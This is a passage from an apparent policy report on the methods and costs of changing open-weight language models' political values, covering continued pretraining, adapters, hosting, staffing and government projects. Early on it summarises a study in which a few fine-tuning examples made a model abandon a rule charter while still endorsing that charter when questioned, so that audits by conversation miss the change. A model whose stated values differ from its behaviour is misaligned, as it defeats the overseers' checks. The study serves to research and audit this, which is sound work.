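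In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that values added this way can be very fragile. They invented a trading world in which a model assigns ships to routes, and trained models on documents describing dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They trained the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of these documents, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later led to different choices, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

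Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. It could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so auditors who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change in its behavior.

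The two studies are consistent if pretraining sets the default and later examples override it wherever they cover the same choice. Only a small part of the post-training that Tice and colleagues used was about safety, and that part focused on misuse and toxic content rather than the kind of dilemma in their test. The 164 examples covered the exact choice that Baines and colleagues tested. If political values work the same way, which neither study tested, fine-tuning should be enough to change a model's answers to the questions a realigner can list, and pretraining will decide many of the other answers.

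Training a model on text that describes a value does not reliably make it follow that value when fine-tuning doesn't demonstrate it. When Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules in fine-tuning, their largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the documents explained those two rules without showing anyone applying them. A realigner who commissions documents about how to report a disputed death toll, for example, should include many examples of someone doing it.

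### Facts that pretraining left out

Teaching a model knowledge it lacks is harder than changing its preferences. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents used in the main stage of pretraining. The resulting models had little knowledge of the subject but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

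O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, these models still remained well behind the unfiltered one. Models that had only been trained to suppress the same knowledge recovered it far sooner, even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated.

This supports the distinction between a model that won't say something and one that never learned it. But the comparison with politics is loose. Technical biology takes a lot of background to understand, whereas a model that can already read about armies, protests and governments needs only a few sentences to learn that soldiers fired on a crowd. Political filters are also likely to miss some material, because novels, foreign news and biographies all mention famous events.

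A cheap alternative is to supply the missing facts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A chatbot that searches a trustworthy archive before answering can therefore make up for many missing facts, but only if its host provides the archive, which someone who downloads only the weights won't have.

### How continued pretraining works

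Continued pretraining starts with choosing a base model and checking its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer built mainly for English may cut a word in another script into many small pieces, which makes every later step more expensive.

The team then collects the text. For an early version of Singapore's SEA-LION models, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (*SEA-LION*, 2025) ran a language classifier over a public archive of web pages, kept the pages in ten languages used in Southeast Asia, and extracted their main text.

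The training task is the same as in the original pretraining. If the model saw only the new text, it would gradually overwrite what it knew about everything else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. So the team mixes in text like that of the original training:

loss = (1 − r) × loss on new text + r × loss on old kinds of text

Here r is the share of old material, which researchers call replay, in the training data. Ng and colleagues tried several mixtures in trial runs of 10 billion tokens each. They settled on 200 billion tokens made up of 55% regional languages, 25% English and 20% computer code, so r was 0.45. Their models stayed competitive with the originals on English tests, which they credit to the English share. Tice and colleagues and Baines and colleagues used half new text and half old.

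Larger training steps speed up learning but erase more of what the model already knew. Teams raise the step size gradually at the start, hold it steady, and often lower it at the end.

A model usually needs post-training again after continued pretraining. Ng and colleagues started from a Llama model that already followed instructions, but continued pretraining eroded that ability. They restored it by training on about 9.5 million examples, mostly English mathematics, code and reasoning, and then 7.3 million more, mostly in regional languages. Finally, they merged the weights of several versions of the model.

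Grafting offers a shortcut. The team trains the base model on the new text, works out how far each weight moved, and adds the same movement to the developer's own chat model:

new chat model = old chat model + (base after training − base before training)

According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), earlier researchers used grafting to add a new language to a chat model. Grafting saves the cost of repeating post-training, but it also keeps the old chat model's refusals and trained opinions, which a realigner would still have to remove by fine-tuning.

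### SEA-LION and its changing base models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, has adapted models from four families. Ng and colleagues describe versions built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that the next generation had a version built on Gemma, trained on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen, trained on about 100 billion tokens in seven. AI Singapore had not published a technical report on the Qwen version by then, so the processor-hours used to train it are unknown.

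The September 2026 versions use NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports the computing used to train them. Continued pretraining of the smaller model (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active) took 150 billion tokens and 114 hours on 32 H200 processors, or 3,655 processor-hours. The larger model (120 billion parameters, 12 billion active) took 33.5 billion tokens and 5,973 processor-hours. The first stage of post-training used 72 processors for 12 hours on the smaller model and 112 processors for 24 hours on the larger, which adds roughly 860 and 2,700 processor-hours. At $4 per processor-hour, the computing comes to about $18,000 for the smaller model and $35,000 for the larger.

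The bigger model's score on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, rose from 49.3 to 63.4, and its Tamil score rose from 21.8 to 56.4. The smaller model's overall score rose less, from 46.9 to 51.6. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A Tamil speaker therefore pays for about five times as many tokens for the same text, and only about a fifth as much Tamil text fits in the model's context window.

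SEA-HELM also tests culture by checking whether a model understands how local things relate to one another and, in Filipino, whether it can suggest fitting behaviour in everyday situations. The larger model's culture score rose in all seven languages, for example from 48.8 to 67.9 in Indonesian. The smaller model scored worse in Tamil, and slightly worse in Thai, than the Nemotron model it started from. The benchmark's safety category covers culturally inappropriate requests.

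None of the eight SEA-HELM categories measures political stance, so a version of SEA-LION built on Qwen could score well on all of them and still give the Chinese government's account of the South China Sea. That matters to several of the countries SEA-LION serves, and a few dozen questions would be enough to test for this.

Changing the base model may not keep out unwanted values. Ng and colleagues used a Qwen model and a Gemma model to write about five million of their post-training examples, so their Llama version also learned partly from Qwen. Their regional text included web pages in Simplified Chinese, the script in which Ko found Beijing's terms for Taiwan more common.

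In the 2026 versions, NVIDIA may have the strongest influence on values. During post-training, the model generated answers and a much larger Nemotron model scored them token by token, which trained the smaller model to match the larger model's choices of token. AI Singapore then merged the result with NVIDIA's own models. This probably improved the model's ability a great deal. It also means that the last large influence on the model's answers came from an American company rather than from Southeast Asian text.

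### Swallow and TAIDE

Researchers in Tokyo built the first version of Swallow, a Japanese model, by training Llama 2 further on about 100 billion tokens of mostly Japanese text. They also added Japanese characters and words to the tokenizer. AI Singapore avoided this step in 2026 because it requires changing the layers that read and write tokens. The Swallow researchers wanted to improve skills such as answering questions and translating, and scores on those tasks don't measure whether the model's opinions moved towards those of Japanese readers.

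Taiwan's government-backed TAIDE has a more political purpose, which is to give Taiwan a Traditional Chinese model that does not come from the mainland. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) lists it among the projects built on Llama. Using an American base model removes one source of Beijing's framing, but Ko's results for NVIDIA's Nemotron show that an American model can still affirm Beijing's position in Simplified characters. Testing Llama and TAIDE on Ko's 22 pairs of statements in both scripts would show what the extra training changed.

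Such a project need not be expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. The 20,000-hour runs by Tice and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10²² calculations, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ per processor-hour. At that speed, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens would take about 1,700 hours and cost less than $7,000. Collecting 40 billion tokens of good Traditional Chinese text that is free to use is likely to be harder than the training.

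### What a new model costs

Training a new model avoids the base model's pretraining altogether. The best-known public example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, the larger version needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about 5.5 million processor-hours at the speed Tice and colleagues achieved.

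| Model | Starting point | Tokens | Processor-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 | 150 billion | 3,655 | $15,000 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B | Nemotron 3 | 33.5 billion | 5,973 | $24,000 |
| SEA-LION v3, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 200 billion | about 9,200 | $37,000 |
| SEA-LION v3, 9B | Gemma 2 | 200 billion | about 15,400 | $61,000 |
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9B | none | 550 billion | about 20,000 | $80,000 |
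| TildeOpen, 30B | none | 2 trillion | about 1.5 million | $6 million |
| Apertus, 70B | none | 15 trillion | about 5.5 million (estimate) | $22 million |

These figures leave out post-training, failed runs and staff. The hours for SEA-LION v3 assume that each of the eight rented machines had eight processors. The cost estimate for TildeOpen is probably too high, because each of its processor-hours did only about a fifth as much work as one of Tice and colleagues' and should have been cheaper to rent. At Tice and colleagues' speed, the same model would have cost about $1.3 million.

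Labor can easily cost more than computing in the smaller projects. Ng and colleagues' paper has 31 authors. If each spent just one month on it at $60 an hour, their time would have cost about $300,000, roughly three times the cost of computing for both models. For a model like Apertus, computing is a much larger share of the total cost.

Apertus also shows how quickly an investment in training from scratch loses value. In its developers' tests, the 70-billion-parameter base model performed about as well as Llama 3.1 of the same size, which Meta had released more than a year earlier, and open models have improved greatly since. AI Singapore gets such improvements by switching to a newer base model, while a team that trains from scratch has to pay to train a new one.

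Countries with small budgets therefore tend to adapt an existing model. Chavez, for example, lists Chile's Latam-GPT as built on Llama. With $500,000 for computing, a team could train a new 70-billion-parameter model on only about 340 billion tokens, around 2% of the number used to train Apertus. The same number of tokens would be more than SEA-LION used in continued pretraining for either of its 2026 models.

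A new model doesn't automatically have new values. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretraining texts of three model families took very similar positions on eight policy issues, even though the texts hardly overlap. They also note that Apertus shares two large datasets with the American OLMo 3. A country that trains on the usual web collections should expect its model to have roughly the same opinions as existing models. To get different opinions, it has to choose different text, as the makers of TildeOpen did when they dropped Russian documents on geopolitics and war. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

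### When each route is worth its price

Choosing a method should start with testing whether the base model contains the relevant facts. If an ablated or steered copy can produce them, or the original can produce them in another language, the model already contains them and fine-tuning is the right tool. If a limited set of facts is missing and the realigner also runs the service, a searchable archive is cheaper than any training.

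Tice and colleagues tried an option between fine-tuning and full continued pretraining, which was to add a small amount of pretraining late. This makes sense when a realigner wants to change how a model behaves on questions nobody can list in advance. The computing is so cheap that the main expense is checking the result. Because training on just 164 examples easily undid a similar effect, the check should come after all other training has finished.

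Continued pretraining on tens of billions of tokens is worth the money when a model lacks a region's language and writing so broadly that it would need thousands of separate corrections. A trial with 10 billion tokens would cost about $1,800 at the training speed of the Llama-based SEA-LION. If the model's answers on political and cultural questions haven't started to change by the end of the trial, the team should check the training text and the post-training before paying for 20 times as much training.

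Training a new model is hard to justify if the only aim is to change its values. It makes sense for a country that needs to know exactly what data its model was trained on, needs a tokenizer designed for its own script, or fears that suppliers will stop publishing weights. That fear is reasonable because Chavez reports that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. But the estimated $22 million cost of Apertus would pay for the computing in about 350 adaptations like the Gemma-based SEA-LION, enough to adapt a newer base model every month for almost 30 years.

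## The full bill: computing, staff, hosting and upkeep

Training is likely to be one of the smaller costs for a realigner who fine-tunes an existing model. Checking the examples, paying staff and running the finished model usually cost far more, and the realigner has to repeat some of the work whenever a better base model appears.

### What training services charge

Several companies train an adapter on a customer's examples and charge for every token they process:

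training cost = examples × tokens per example × passes through the data × price per token

If each example takes 2,000 tokens, including both question and answer, a set of 40,000 examples (about the size of Perplexity's) comes to 80 million tokens, and a set of 460,000 (the size of Microsoft's) comes to 920 million. The table shows the cost of one training pass through each set at the prices Together AI's *Pricing* listed on 30 November 2026, and at the prices Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed earlier that month for Tinker, the company's training service.

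| Base model | Together, 80 million tokens | Together, 920 million | Tinker, 80 million tokens | Tinker, 920 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B | $27 | $313 | $117 | $1,346 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | $448 | $5,152 | $528 | $6,072 |
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) | $1,200 | $13,800 | $387 | $4,453 |
| GLM-5.2 (Together), GLM-5.3 (Tinker) | $3,200 | $36,800 | $1,166 | $13,414 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion) | not listed | not listed | $2,560 | $29,440 |

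Tinker charges four times as much as Together for the small Qwen model and a third as much for Kimi K2.6. The low Kimi price applies to examples of up to 32,000 tokens. For examples of up to 128,000 tokens, Tinker charges $15.40 per million tokens, close to Together's $15.

Tinker's prices for mixture-of-experts models depend on their active parameters. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active, so training it costs only slightly more per token than training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses all its parameters on every token.

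Training often costs many times as much as a single pass through the data. The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) describes four passes for Hermes 3, a family of fine-tuned Llama models. Examples for a reasoning model might take 10,000 tokens each instead of 2,000. Four passes over 40,000 examples of that length would cost 20 times the figures in the table, or about $540 for the small Qwen model and $24,000 for Kimi K2.6 at Together. Preference training costs about two and a half times as much per token as supervised training.

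For small models, renting a processor can be cheaper than using Tinker. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) estimates that a rented A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre processor, can train an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on 14 million tokens an hour. At $1.30 an hour, that is $0.09 per million tokens, compared with $0.40 on Tinker when he wrote. Huynh was writing for Beam, which rents out processors, but he also points out that renters pay for every hour spent fixing a bug, while Tinker customers pay only for tokens. He estimates that renting becomes cheaper once the processor is busy about 40–50% of the time.

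### Bills from published experiments

Researchers have changed small models' behaviour for even less than these prices suggest. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained three models to stop adopting users' wrong answers. Six supervised training runs on Tinker cost about $9 in total, including data generation. Three runs of their method, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training, cost about $50. Testing the models cost another $47. Their method cut the rate of adopted wrong answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for supervised training.

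*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) is closer to realignment. It describes adapters that change the values expressed by models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training for each value took about three hours on one A100, which would cost about $4 at the rate Huynh quotes. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which is about detecting evasive political answers, reports training an adapter for a 32-billion-parameter model in under 18 minutes on one H100. That would cost about $1.20 at the $3.99 an hour that Together AI charges for H100s in a cluster. Generating the test answers took much longer than training.

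Whole projects use far more computing than single runs. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), one training run took three to six hours on eight processors, or 24 to 48 processor-hours. All the experiments together took 651 processor-days (about 15,600 processor-hours), as much as several hundred runs. The experiments behind *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* took just under an hour each, but there were about 10,000 of them, and together they took about 12,000 processor-hours. Both projects compared many variants, which a realigner doesn't need to do. Still, budgeting for at least ten passes through the data seems sensible, since that covers about three attempts of three passes each.

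Audits can also use more computing than expected. Buying 9,000 answers by the token and having two models judge them costs about $70, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used 1,288 processor-hours to test for political bias, which would cost up to $5,100 at H100 prices. Scoring fixed answers to the Political Compass took 40 of those hours, while a single comparison of chat answers took 672 because it kept seven processors running for four days.

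Post-training a national model is a much larger job. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports using about 17,200 processor-hours for supervised fine-tuning, more than two-thirds of the number used in the main phase of continued pretraining. At Together's on-demand price of $5.99 an hour for an H200, those hours would cost about $103,000, excluding tests, discarded runs and machine translation.

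### Why full fine-tuning costs more

All the Tinker prices are for adapters. Full fine-tuning needs about the same amount of arithmetic but much more memory. The usual rule of thumb gives the arithmetic:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so training it on 920 million tokens takes 6 × 37 billion × 920 million, or about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it reaches 40% of that speed, the job takes 143 hours and costs about $570. Together AI charges $6,440 to train an adapter on that many tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model of the same size. Its price is probably higher because it includes idle machines and profit, and because large mixture-of-experts models rarely train at 40% of peak speed.

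The memory depends on all the parameters, including the inactive ones:

memory ≈ 16 bytes × total parameters

The next table applies both formulas to a set of 920 million tokens.

| Model | Memory | 80-gigabyte processors | Rent per day at $3.99 an hour | Time for the arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.13 terabytes | 2 | $190 | 16 hours |
| R1 | 10.7 terabytes | 134 | $12,800 | 64 minutes |
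| Kimi K2.6 | 16 terabytes | 200 | $19,200 | 37 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8 terabytes | 560 | $53,600 | 43 minutes |

Kimi K3 is the largest of these models, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Fine-tuning all its weights would require renting about 560 processors for 43 minutes of arithmetic. In practice it would take more processors, because the table leaves out the memory for activations. The rental would also last days, because loading the model, testing the set-up and recovering from crashes take much longer than the arithmetic itself.

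Keeping some of the numbers in a computer's ordinary memory lets developers use fewer processors, but it slows training down. Hermes 3's developers did this with the 405-billion-parameter Llama and estimate that it reduced training efficiency by 45%. That run took 2,086 processor-hours, which would cost $8,300 at Together's H100 price, compared with 147 hours and $590 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Together also lists a second, slightly higher set of training prices, apparently for full fine-tuning, but only for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

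The extra expense of full fine-tuning may bring very little benefit. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to recognise unsafe prompts. At conventional settings, full fine-tuning beat adapters by two to three percentage points. For one of the two types of model, they then chose the learning rate for both methods through the same search, and the difference disappeared. Those models had only 400 million parameters, and the task was classification, so the result may not hold for a large chatbot. The paper also cites work on a 7-billion-parameter Llama in which a large adapter matched full fine-tuning at learning to follow instructions but not in continued pretraining. For training on a few thousand corrected answers, an adapter seems a sensible first choice.

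### Examples and reviewers

Models write training examples very cheaply. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) puts the cost at about 1.5 cents per conversation, including the ones its filters rejected. At that rate, 40,000 examples cost $600 and 460,000 cost $6,900. Plainer text can cost even less. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) reports generating 200 million tokens of training data with a small OpenAI model for about $120.

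Paying a person to spend five minutes checking an example, at an assumed $60 an hour, costs $5, more than 300 times the cost of generating it. At that rate, checking all 40,000 examples would cost $200,000, checking 460,000 would cost $2.3 million, and checking a carefully chosen set of 2,400 would cost $12,000. Choosing fewer examples therefore saves far more on reviewers than on computing.

Review has to be paid for separately in each language, because someone who reads Lao usually can't check Tamil. Models also write less well in small languages, so reviewers have to correct grammar and vocabulary as well as facts. If that doubles the review time to ten minutes per example, 2,400 examples take 400 hours and cost $24,000 per language, or $240,000 for ten languages. A project may also struggle to find reviewers who speak the language, know the disputed history and have no stake in the dispute.

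### Staff

At $60 an hour, a full-time month costs about $10,000, including the employer's contributions. Salaries vary so much between countries that readers should replace this figure with their own. The next table gives plausible staffing, in months of full-time work, for a university project and for a ministry that wants to offer a chatbot to the public. It leaves out the hours that auditors and reviewers spend on individual questions and examples.

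| Role | University group | Ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead, who settles what the model should say | 2 | 9 |
| Engineers who prepare data and train the model | 4 | 18 |
| Manager of the reviewers | 1 | 9 |
| Evaluator | 1 | 9 |
| Engineer who sets up the public service | 0 | 9 |
| Total months | 8 | 54 |
| Cost | $80,000 | $540,000 |

AI agents could considerably reduce the months of engineering work, since they already write training code and run experiments with little help. They would save less of the lead's time, because a ministry still has to decide how its chatbot will describe a border dispute or a massacre, consult the people affected and defend the result in public.

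### Hosting and the traffic needed to pay for it

Together AI rents out B200s, a newer and larger NVIDIA processor, for $9.29 an hour each in a dedicated service. Eight of them cost $74.32 an hour, or about $54,000 for a 730-hour month. Their combined memory is about 1,440 gigabytes, enough for the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 at 8 bits per weight.

Users of the original GLM-5.3 don't have to rent anything, because a host runs one copy for all its customers and charges each of them by the token. Together's prices for it are $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million tokens of output. A realigned version usually has no such shared service, so whoever offers it has to pay for the processors even when nobody is using them. The number of messages at which the two cost the same is:

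break-even messages = monthly rent ÷ shared price of one message

A message with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.0014 + $0.0022 = $0.0036 on the shared service. At that price, $54,254 would pay for about 15 million messages a month, or 500,000 a day. Handling that many would require generating an average of 2,900 output tokens a second, and more at busy hours, so a popular service might need extra processors before it reached that volume.

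Most realigned models would have far less traffic. At 10,000 messages a day, the original model would cost about $1,100 a month through the shared service, while the realigned version would still cost $54,000. Each answer from the realigned version would cost 18 cents, about 50 times as much as one from the original.

Hosting a smaller model loses less money when traffic is low, but the break-even point is nearly the same. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 can run on one H100, which costs $5.49 an hour, or $4,000 a month, in Together's dedicated service. But the shared service charges only $0.0003 for the same message with that model, so the break-even traffic is still about 450,000 messages a day.

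Many adapters can run on one copy of their base model, so organisations that share a copy each need less traffic to break even. If 20 organisations each put an adapter on the same eight B200s, each pays about $2,700 a month and breaks even at 25,000 messages a day. The processors must still handle 500,000 messages a day in total to match the shared price. The organisations also have to agree on one base model and when to replace it.

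An organisation that needs the model only during office hours can also switch the processors off the rest of the time. Running eight B200s for 12 hours each weekday would cost about $19,300 a month. Reserving them in a cluster for more than 90 days lowers the price to $7.99 an hour per processor, which saves only 14%.

The largest open models cost much more to host. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights at four bits each, but according to Thunder Compute it still needs about 1.56 terabytes of memory, slightly more than eight B200s have. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports a recommended minimum of 64 processors, which would cost $434,000 a month at the B200 price. A cheaper set-up may work for a small number of users. Dell's model hub lists a Dell server with B300 processors as compatible with the model. Eight B300s hold about 2.3 terabytes and would cost $67,000 a month at Together's price.

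The model's licence could add to a commercial host's costs. Moonshot AI requires a company to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 or its derivatives commercially if the company sells access to language models and its group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months. The licence gives no price for this agreement. It exempts internal use, so a ministry that runs the model only for its own staff would not need one.

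### Moving to a new base model

Moonshot AI released at least five Kimi models in the first eleven months of 2026. Lattice Docs' *kimi-k25-specs* (2026) dates K2.5 to January, and Local AI Master dates K2.6 to 20 April. K2.7 Code followed, then K3 in July, and by November Thinking Machines was offering to train K3.1 Pro.

Nobody has to follow every release, because downloaded weights keep working. But anyone who depends on an outside company may have little choice. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* explains that the company may begin retiring a model when a comparable or better version arrives in the same family. The company retired 19 models on 12 June 2026 and Kimi K2.5 a month later, less than six months after that model's release.

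Hosts also drop models quickly. Doubleword's *Inkling* records that the company shut down its service for Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open model, on 30 October 2026. Vercel's *Thinking Machines models* gives the model's release date as 15 July, 15 weeks earlier. Baseten, another host, gives 30 days' notice of such changes and lets customers move to a dedicated deployment of the old model. That keeps the realigned version running, but its owner then pays for the processors around the clock.

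An adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, so moving to a new base model means training again. This is easy for a team that has kept its training examples, and a team that has only the old model can use it to write new ones. In *TuneShift-KD* (2026), writing new examples and training on them took about six times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and cost about $14 for a small Llama model trained on school mathematics. For political answers, the new examples would also repeat any mistakes the old model makes, so the team would need to check them again.

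Moving to a new Kimi model would cost a team with 40,000 examples about $18,000. That includes about $4,200 for a repeat audit, about $3,600 for three passes of training at Together's K2.6 price, and $10,000 for a month of an engineer's time. A team that started with K2.5 and moved to each of the four later releases would have spent at least $71,000, most of it on staff.

### Three budgets

The first budget is for a hobbyist who trains an adapter for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 5,000 generated examples, reads some of them, and publishes the result for others to run. The second is for a university group that adapts the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with 40,000 examples, has people check 2,400 in each of three languages, and publishes the adapter. The group rents eight B200 GPUs for 100 hours of testing, and for 40 more after it moves to a new base model.

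The third is for a ministry that offers a public chatbot based on Kimi K2.6. The ministry uses 460,000 generated examples, has people check 2,400 in each of five languages at ten minutes each, and hires two separate teams of auditors. It runs two groups of eight B200 GPUs around the clock so that the service keeps running if one breaks down, and it employs three permanent staff.

Each budget covers the initial work and a year of use. Training includes ten passes through the data at Together's prices. Upkeep includes one move to a new base model for the hobbyist and the university, and two for the ministry.

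| | Hobbyist | University group | Ministry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | $70 | $18,400 | $36,700 |
| Data and review | $75 | $36,600 | $126,900 |
| Training | $34 | $4,500 | $138,000 |
| Staff | unpaid | $80,000 | $540,000 |
| Hosting | none | $7,400 | $1,302,000 |
| Upkeep | $80 | $18,500 | $459,600 |
| Total | about $260 | about $165,000 | about $2.6 million |

The hobbyist's time is worth far more than the cash spent. If the project takes 240 hours, the work would be worth $14,400 at $60 an hour, more than 50 times as much. Even if the cash figure were ten times too low, most people with a good graphics card could still afford it. Underestimating the hours is the bigger risk, because checking all 5,000 examples at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours.

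Labor, including the hours of auditors and reviewers, accounts for about 90% of the university group's total cost. Halving the hourly rate would lower the total to about $91,000, and doubling the rate would raise the total to $314,000. If training cost ten times as much as planned, the total would rise by about a third.

Hosting makes up half of the ministry's bill, and the choice of model could change the bill more than any other decision. Local AI Master estimates that four B200s can run Kimi K2.6, so a ministry with little traffic that accepted occasional breakdowns could pay about $326,000 a year for hosting instead of $1.3 million. Hosting Kimi K3 on 64 processors would cost $5.2 million a year. The total bill could range from about $1.6 million to more than $6.5 million. Training the adapters on Tinker instead would save about $150,000, or 6% of the original total.

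All three budgets could also go out of date within months, and prices sometimes rise. Huynh reports that in July 2026 Tinker raised its prices by about 10% for training and about 50% for generating text, citing the rising cost of computing. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* gives $2 an hour as roughly the market rate for an H100 in December 2025. A year later Together charged $3.99 an hour, or $2 for processors it could take back at any time. The cheaper option suits a training run that can restart, but a public chatbot needs processors that stay available.

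If the ministry's chatbot mostly answers simple questions, a 9-billion-parameter model might be good enough. Running it on two H100s would cost about $96,000 a year, and salaries would then become the largest expense.

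## Who pays now, and which versions spread

Several kinds of payer cover parts of the cost of realignment, but few pay both to change a model's political values and to keep it running for the public. Most people use the developers' original versions, even when a realigned one is available for free.

### Hobbyists, companies and hosts

A hobbyist can change a small model for a few hundred dollars and leave the hosting to whoever downloads it. The fullest count of such work, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by the security research company 10a Labs (2026), covers models whose makers removed safety refusals. It is evidence about how modified models spread, not about how many people realign political values. It found at least 1,055 producers of these models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, and six in ten had published only one. Most hobbyists probably want a model for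 their own use or a reputation among other users. A few earn money, and one company paid a hobbyist to make a version of a Mistral model and now sells access to it by the token.

Companies pay when a changed model helps them sell something else. Perplexity wanted to use R1's reasoning in its search products, where the Chinese model's refusals would have been embarrassing. OpenRouter's *Perplexity* (2025), a listing on a service that passes requests to many hosts, describes one of these products as based on R1, "uncensored and hosted in US datacenters". Once Perplexity had paid for the change, publishing the weights cost it little and brought publicity. Microsoft offered its version to cloud customers, who pay to run it. Smaller companies, such as Multiverse Computing and Hirundo, use their modified models to advertise their methods.

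These motives last only as long as the base model is worth selling. By October 2025, Perplexity had just two models on its Hugging Face page, R1 1776 and the 70-billion-parameter version. It had updated neither since February and had not published a realigned version of any later DeepSeek model there.

Hosts profit from models that others trained. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later*, use of R1 and another DeepSeek model on outside hosts grew nearly twentyfold after R1's release, while traffic to DeepSeek's own website fell. Those hosts could have offered R1 1776 instead of R1, but they would have had to test it and explain the difference to customers, and would have gained only if customers cared about that difference.

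Hosts also drop models that no longer attract enough traffic. In August 2026 the cloud company DigitalOcean retired several models, including the original Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and told customers to move to newer ones (DigitalOcean's *Release Note*, 2026). A realigned version may therefore lose its host simply because of its age.

### Universities

A university group can usually afford an adapter and a careful audit, but not a public service that runs day and night. From this work it gains publications, trained students and sometimes a model for its own language, as the Tokyo researchers did with Swallow.

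Universities already use open-weight models heavily. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model in the research. This count excludes papers that only mention a model or only used one to help with the writing. Among the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight family, including 22.0% that used Qwen. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026.

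Much of this growth comes from China. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. In the latter group, 18.5% used open-weight models from outside China. Language, habit and easy access probably explain more of the difference than politics does.

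The study covers which models scientists use, not whether they modify those models. Still, a group that already runs Qwen for its research has the equipment and some of the skills needed to realign it.

### Governments

Governments are the most likely to pay for a public service, because they don't need to make a profit to justify the expense. The 2026 Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the Index's authors, analyses the 50 that are language-model projects.

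Forty of the 50 projects disclose how they build their models. Seventeen train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, and four do both. The 23 projects that use an existing model name 36 base models between them, since several use more than one:

| Base model | Country of developer | Times used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | France | 7 |
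| Gemma | United States | 6 |
| Qwen | China | 5 |
| Whisper, which transcribes speech | United States | 3 |
| Other | not given | 1 |

Llama was therefore still the usual choice of governments at the end of 2025, when the data stop, but Qwen was gaining. Singapore's SEA-LION is the only project launched before 2025 that uses Qwen, but one new project chose it in each quarter of 2025. Two are in Thailand, one is in the United Arab Emirates and one is in Uganda. Chavez estimates that, at this pace, Chinese models could be the base for about a quarter of new government-backed models by the end of 2027. That projection is based on only four projects, so one more or one fewer would change it noticeably.

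By contrast, no new project in the Index has used Mistral's models since Poland's PLLuM in February 2025, and European governments have increasingly trained models from scratch. Morocco has since agreed to develop models with Mistral in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh, so the pause may not last.

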